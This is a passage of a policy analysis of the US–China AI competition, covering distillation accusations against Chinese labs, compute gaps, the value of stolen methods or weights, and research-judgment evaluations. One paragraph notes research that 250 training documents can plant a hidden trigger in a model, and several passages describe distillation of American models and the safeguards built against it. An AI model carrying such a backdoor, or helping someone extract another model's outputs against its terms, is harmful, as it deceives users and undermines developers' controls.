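If the counts are right, the exchanges are too few to replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and facts from an enormous body of text. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 words, they would total about 150 billion words, or 3 per cent of a training set of 5 trillion. But developers need far fewer examples for the next stage, when they teach the model to reason, write software and carry out tasks. DeepSeek's experiment with the small model used 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's exchanges would provide nearly 190 times as many.

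On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

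### Replies and government action

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Alibaba had also not responded in June, when the state-owned Global Times asked about an earlier accusation by Anthropic (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

China's foreign ministry called the American claims unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models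 on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but this does not answer the charge that companies broke their suppliers' terms to build competing products.

It is unclear whether breaking those terms is also a crime. Lohn doubts that existing American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage clearly cover distillation. In April 2026 Kratsios issued a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The same month a House committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the Commerce Department identify and punish foreign companies that distil American models (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). A second bill, from October, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan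 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

The US government has been slower to impose penalties. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had not blacklisted anyone for distillation by mid-October. In November it blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but over access to restricted chips, and Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

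### The gap at the end of 2026

Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, according to Lohn. Chinese companies have also taken the lead in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so comparisons between open-weight and closed models give a rough idea of how far China trails. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months in 2026 between the best open-weight and closed models on its general index. In cybersecurity it put the gap at six to seven months in October (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, when it tested models from Z.ai and DeepSeek for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

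The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

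All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, and American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. In April 2026, for example, Lohn noted that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos. The full gap is roughly:

Full gap = public gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If an American laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory waits only one month, then a four-month gap between their releases of comparable models means the Chinese laboratory is seven months behind. These delays vary from model to model, and companies rarely disclose them. Developers can distill only models they can query, so distillation does much less to close the part of the gap that comes from unreleased models.

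### How much of the closeness comes from distillation?

A gap of a few months between American and Chinese models could have any of several causes. A company that distils an American model has to wait for its release, collect its answers and then finish training its own model. A company that relies on published research has to wait for the papers. A company that works independently with fewer chips would also tend to release its models later.

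The American agencies and Toner disagree about how important distillation is. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies consider it the core of Chinese AI development. Toner thinks it is probably not the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly, and that several other factors matter at least as much. She also says there is too little public information to judge its size. The agencies may have secret evidence, but neither they nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

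Shared mistakes, which helped show that Huawei had copied Cisco's code, are weaker evidence of copying between AI models. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but a model can learn to do this from ordinary web pages, because the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT.

A model's design is better evidence of its developer's own ability, because another model's answers do not reveal how that model was designed. DeepSeek published its own methods for reducing the memory and computation a large model needs, which it could not have learned by collecting answers from Claude or GPT. Its engineers clearly understand the technology well enough to do more than imitate it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also misses some of what makes the original model good. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories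 could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which does not appear in their models' answers.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Even if its models kept up with Moonshot's and Z.ai's, that would not prove that distillation adds little, because ByteDance is much richer than either company and its extra spending could hide what it lost by not distilling.

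The best evidence may come from the American companies' new safeguards. Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers getting 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude, EconoTimes reports. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

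Moonshot's search for new teacher models suggests that distillation had some value to it. The delay at Z.ai is harder to interpret. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters (weights), four times as many as the company's existing model, and a project that much bigger could easily run late for other reasons. The account of the delay also comes from one anonymous person. New American limits on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, which will make the causes of any later delays harder to identify.

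A better test would compare the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai with ByteDance's on private benchmarks, adjusting for the computing power each company used. If Moonshot and Z.ai fell several months further behind while ByteDance did not, distillation would look very important. For now, Toner's view fits the evidence better than the agencies' does. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months in the later stages of training, but it does not explain how they learned to build large models.

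## Would acquired know-how bring parity in AI?

AI resembles telecoms in its software and chipmaking in its hardware. Chinese laboratories can understand and copy American methods at least as easily as Huawei's engineers learned to build telephone switches. But training and running models also takes computing power, which comes from the advanced chips that China has the most trouble making.

### The six conditions applied to AI

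Few companies will sell their know-how to Chinese AI developers, and American companies do not license their best training methods to them. Lohn notes that the big American developers also block their services in China, as do China's internet controls. But Huawei built base stations without buying a competitor's design, and papers and released models already provide much of what a licence would.

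More of the know-how in AI can be written down than in any of the six industries. A stolen copy of a program does the same calculations as the original, whereas engineers have to retune a copied chip recipe on every machine. The main exception is the skill of keeping tens of thousands of chips working together, and part of that skill is specific to one make of chip.

Chinese laboratories can absorb what they acquire, since DeepSeek has published original methods. Their customers also accept models that are slightly behind. According to Lohn, Chinese developers compete mainly on reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. Huawei and ZTE entered the telephone market in a similar way, with small rural exchanges.

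The frontier moves even faster in AI than in mobile networks. How much that matters depends largely on who supplies the chips, as it did for Huawei.

AI differs most from telecoms in access to complementary inputs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* credits China with a big energy advantage, but a developer can use the power only if it has chips to run. Money is a tighter limit than electricity. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chips are the worst shortage, because American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the best ones at any price.

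### How much less compute China has

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Nvidia is the leading American one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each is about a seventh as powerful, so Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute. The full report from Epoch AI, which published their article, converts each company's mix of chips into units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022:

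23 million ÷ 880,000 ≈ 26

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range that most favour Huawei, it would produce only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures are based on theoretical speeds, and Nvidia's more mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Half of its chips for 2026 probably use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

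Comparing Huawei with Nvidia understates China's computing power, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they imported legally, bought from smugglers or rented in data centres abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. If most were as good as an H100, they would match the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

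Estimates of the national gap are therefore much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts it at about sixfold, counting all the compute available to Chinese firms. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* estimates roughly sevenfold, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) about ninefold.

Rhodium Group also modelled two scenarios for how the gap might change. In the first, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. In the second, it cracks down on rentals and smuggling and withdraws its licences to sell an older Nvidia chip.

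| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals allowed | 7× | 3× | 5× |
| Strict controls | 12× | 5× | 17× |

Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two. In both scenarios, Chinese chip production makes a large difference by 2030.

Some Chinese developers already train on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. But CEIAS finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to Chinese chip software, which it calls bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Developers can still use the software, but doing so costs more.

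### What a stolen method is worth

A better training method gets more out of the same chips, so it can partly make up for a shortage. The comparison between a leader and a rival is:

Effective gap = (leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) × (leader's efficiency ÷ rival's efficiency)

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and only the leader has a method that triples efficiency. The gap in effective compute is 10 × 3, or thirty-fold. If the rival steals the method, the gap falls to ten-fold. If the leader's methods then improve threefold in a year and the rival's do not improve, the gap returns to thirty-fold.

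The assumption that the leader's methods improve threefold a year is reasonable but uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites one estimate of 3.2-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8, and another that works out at 2.7-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also includes estimates based on individual models, which range from 2- to 400-fold, but describes this method as unreliable.

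It is less reasonable to assume that the rival stands still, because a laboratory that can use a stolen method can usually improve its own. How long the gain lasts depends on how much faster the leader improves:

| Leader's yearly improvement, relative to the rival's | Time until the stolen gain is gone |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.7 years |
| 2× | 19 months |
| 3× | 12 months |
| 6× | 7 months |

The rival keeps the benefit indefinitely if it and the leader improve at the same rate. If the leader is not yet using the stolen method, the theft cuts the gap from ten-fold to about three-fold until the leader adopts it too.

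*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, more spending and better methods together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold gap equals about 18 months of growth and a tenfold gap equals 12, so the theft saves the rival about six months.

The illustration also assumes that a method helps both laboratories equally, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

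They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, most of the gains they could explain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The benefit of both changes varies with scale.

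In their extrapolation, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year while compute grows about 4.1-fold, so the advantage changes about 2.2-fold for every tenfold difference in compute. If a stolen method of this kind tripled the leader's efficiency, it would improve the efficiency of a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute only about 1.4-fold, and the gap would fall from thirty-fold to 22-fold instead of to ten-fold. Most of the smaller improvements seem to work equally well at any scale, so the original calculation holds for them.

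The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and did not cover anything invented after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were building ever larger models. A laboratory short of chips has good reason to look for methods that suit smaller scales.

Dependence on scale could also make some secrets more valuable to a laboratory with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may look unimpressive in small tests and show its benefit only in expensive ones. A rival that could not afford those tests would learn a lot from a stolen list of the methods that had passed them.

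### An insight, a recipe and the weights

How much a theft helps also depends on what the thief takes. Nobody appears to have measured how long each kind of secret stays useful, so the last column of this table is a judgment.

| Stolen item | What the thief can do with it | What the thief still needs | How long it probably stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insight | Improve its next model | Researchers who understand it, and compute to use it | Months for a small trick, years for a new design |
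| A full training recipe | Train a similar model and adapt the recipe for later ones | The data, and about as much compute as the original took | One or two generations of models |
| Model weights | Run, modify and distil the model at once | Chips to run it | Until the thief could have trained an equal model |

A training recipe is less useful to a laboratory with few chips. If the leader trained its model in three months, a rival with a tenth of the chips would need 30 months to follow the same recipe. The model would be obsolete by then, so the rival would have to train a smaller one. Its researchers would still learn a lot from the recipe, much as Soviet training helped Chinese steelworkers adopt technology the Soviet experts had never brought.

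Stolen weights get around the shortage of training chips. If Chinese models trail by six months, the thief gains about that much time, or more if the stolen model is unreleased. But the thief does not learn how to train a successor, unless the stolen model is capable enough to do that research.

A thief also has to trust that the stolen model hasn't been sabotaged. Lohn cites research showing that 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant a hidden trigger, and says that Chinese officials worry about foreign models for reasons like this. Soviet engineers had a similar problem when they copied chips that the CIA had arranged to be faulty.

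### Is tacit knowledge becoming easier to copy?

In the older industries, theft worked badly partly because the most useful skills were in people's heads. Lohn argues that AI agents are changing this. A company that wants agents to do its work has to give them its procedures, past problems and conversations in digital form. His example is an EUV lithography machine, which takes decades of engineers' experience to keep running, even with the designs. As engineers pass that experience on to agents, hackers can steal more of it.

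He gives no measurements, and the argument is probably stronger for some industries than others. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so an agent's records can include the failed experiments that a finished recipe leaves out. But an agent could not have recorded the length of the lead in Collins's laser unless somebody had measured it. Polishing a mirror for an EUV machine also depends on physical skills and equipment that written records only partly cover.

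A model may also acquire its own judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back, so differences in coding skill did not affect the scores. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems under the same conditions.

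Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months.

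The test covers only part of a researcher's judgment, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and gave the models a clear score to improve. When they hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, its efficiency fell by about half, though they tried this on only four problems and the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. None of the 540 model solutions they examined contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so these problems may not have required one.

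If a model's weights encode good research judgment, stealing them could transfer some of what companies used to get only by hiring people. Liang reportedly brought 200 engineers to SMIC, whereas a thief could run hundreds of copies of a model within days. But the copies would lack the findings from the leader's latest experiments unless those were in the training data or the thief also took the records.

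The thief would also need compute to run experiments. If it had a tenth of the leader's chips and the stolen model was 2.3 times as efficient a researcher as human experts, it would get less than a quarter as much from its experiments as a leader using human experts. The leader would presumably use the model too, so the thief would get only a tenth as much as the leader.

A company may not need to steal this judgment, since anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5 and ask it to plan experiments. Stolen weights would matter more for models the leader has not released, or if the leader cut off the company's access.

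### Three views of what decides the race

People who think secrets are decisive expect theft to have large and sudden effects. Parrack calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing weights or methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy in which stolen technology and smuggled chips keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. On this view, better security at American laboratories should greatly widen the gap, and a theft of weights should close it within weeks.

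Others think compute is decisive, including Parrack, who considers it the lasting American advantage. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals secrets and weights and still trails by three to six months through 2028. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The group also modelled a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as today's best. Progress in the model was only 25 times faster, because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

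Even if compute matters that much, Chinese models can stay close to American ones partly because many companies share each country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 3.5-fold gap amounts to about six and a half months, which is close to the measured gap between Chinese and American models. The match may be a coincidence, since the calculation assumes both sides use equally good methods. By the same arithmetic, doubling the compute gap would put Chinese models nearly four months further behind.

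A third view is that Chinese laboratories would soon catch up, with or without theft. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the American lead in total compute would matter more. Chinese models were still months behind at the end of 2026. But the AI Futures Project thinks methods leak quickly through papers, hiring and conversations with the models themselves, keeping all the big companies within about a year of one another. If so, stopping theft would hardly change the gap.

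Together, the second and third views fit the evidence. Leaked methods would explain why the gap is only months, and compute would explain why it has not closed. The view that secrets are decisive has not really been tested, because no theft of a leading model's weights has come to light. The coming year may not settle the question either, because two causes could widen the gap at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could reach nine months and cites both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

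A Chinese developer that stole the weights of a particular American model could well match that model. To keep up, it would need to steal again or train equally good successors, and it cannot count on training them without more chips. Domestic EUV machines, which would help most, are probably more than a decade away.

### Matching a model and matching its use

A country with an equal model but fewer chips can run fewer copies of it, so it does not have parity in volume. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China spends half of its unit on research and the United States spends the same amount, the compute left for running models is:

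(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

Parrack uses this calculation to argue that the United States could run 17 times as much AI even without a lead in research. A company with less efficient chips also pays more for each answer.

Chinese developers could still win many users abroad despite the compute shortage at home. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread.

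Having the chips does not guarantee that businesses will make good use of AI either. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) argues that a country gains most from a technology like AI by spreading it through the whole economy. Ding attributes the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914 to its use of machine tools in almost every industry, rather than to dominance in the most important inventions. He doubts that China is well placed to do the same with AI. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate, and China had less than half as many skilled AI practitioners.

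Those figures are old, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese companies have since made adoption a priority. Their free models could help, because a factory or hospital can adapt one to its own needs without paying for a licence. But American firms can download the same models, so releasing them does not by itself give China an advantage in using AI.
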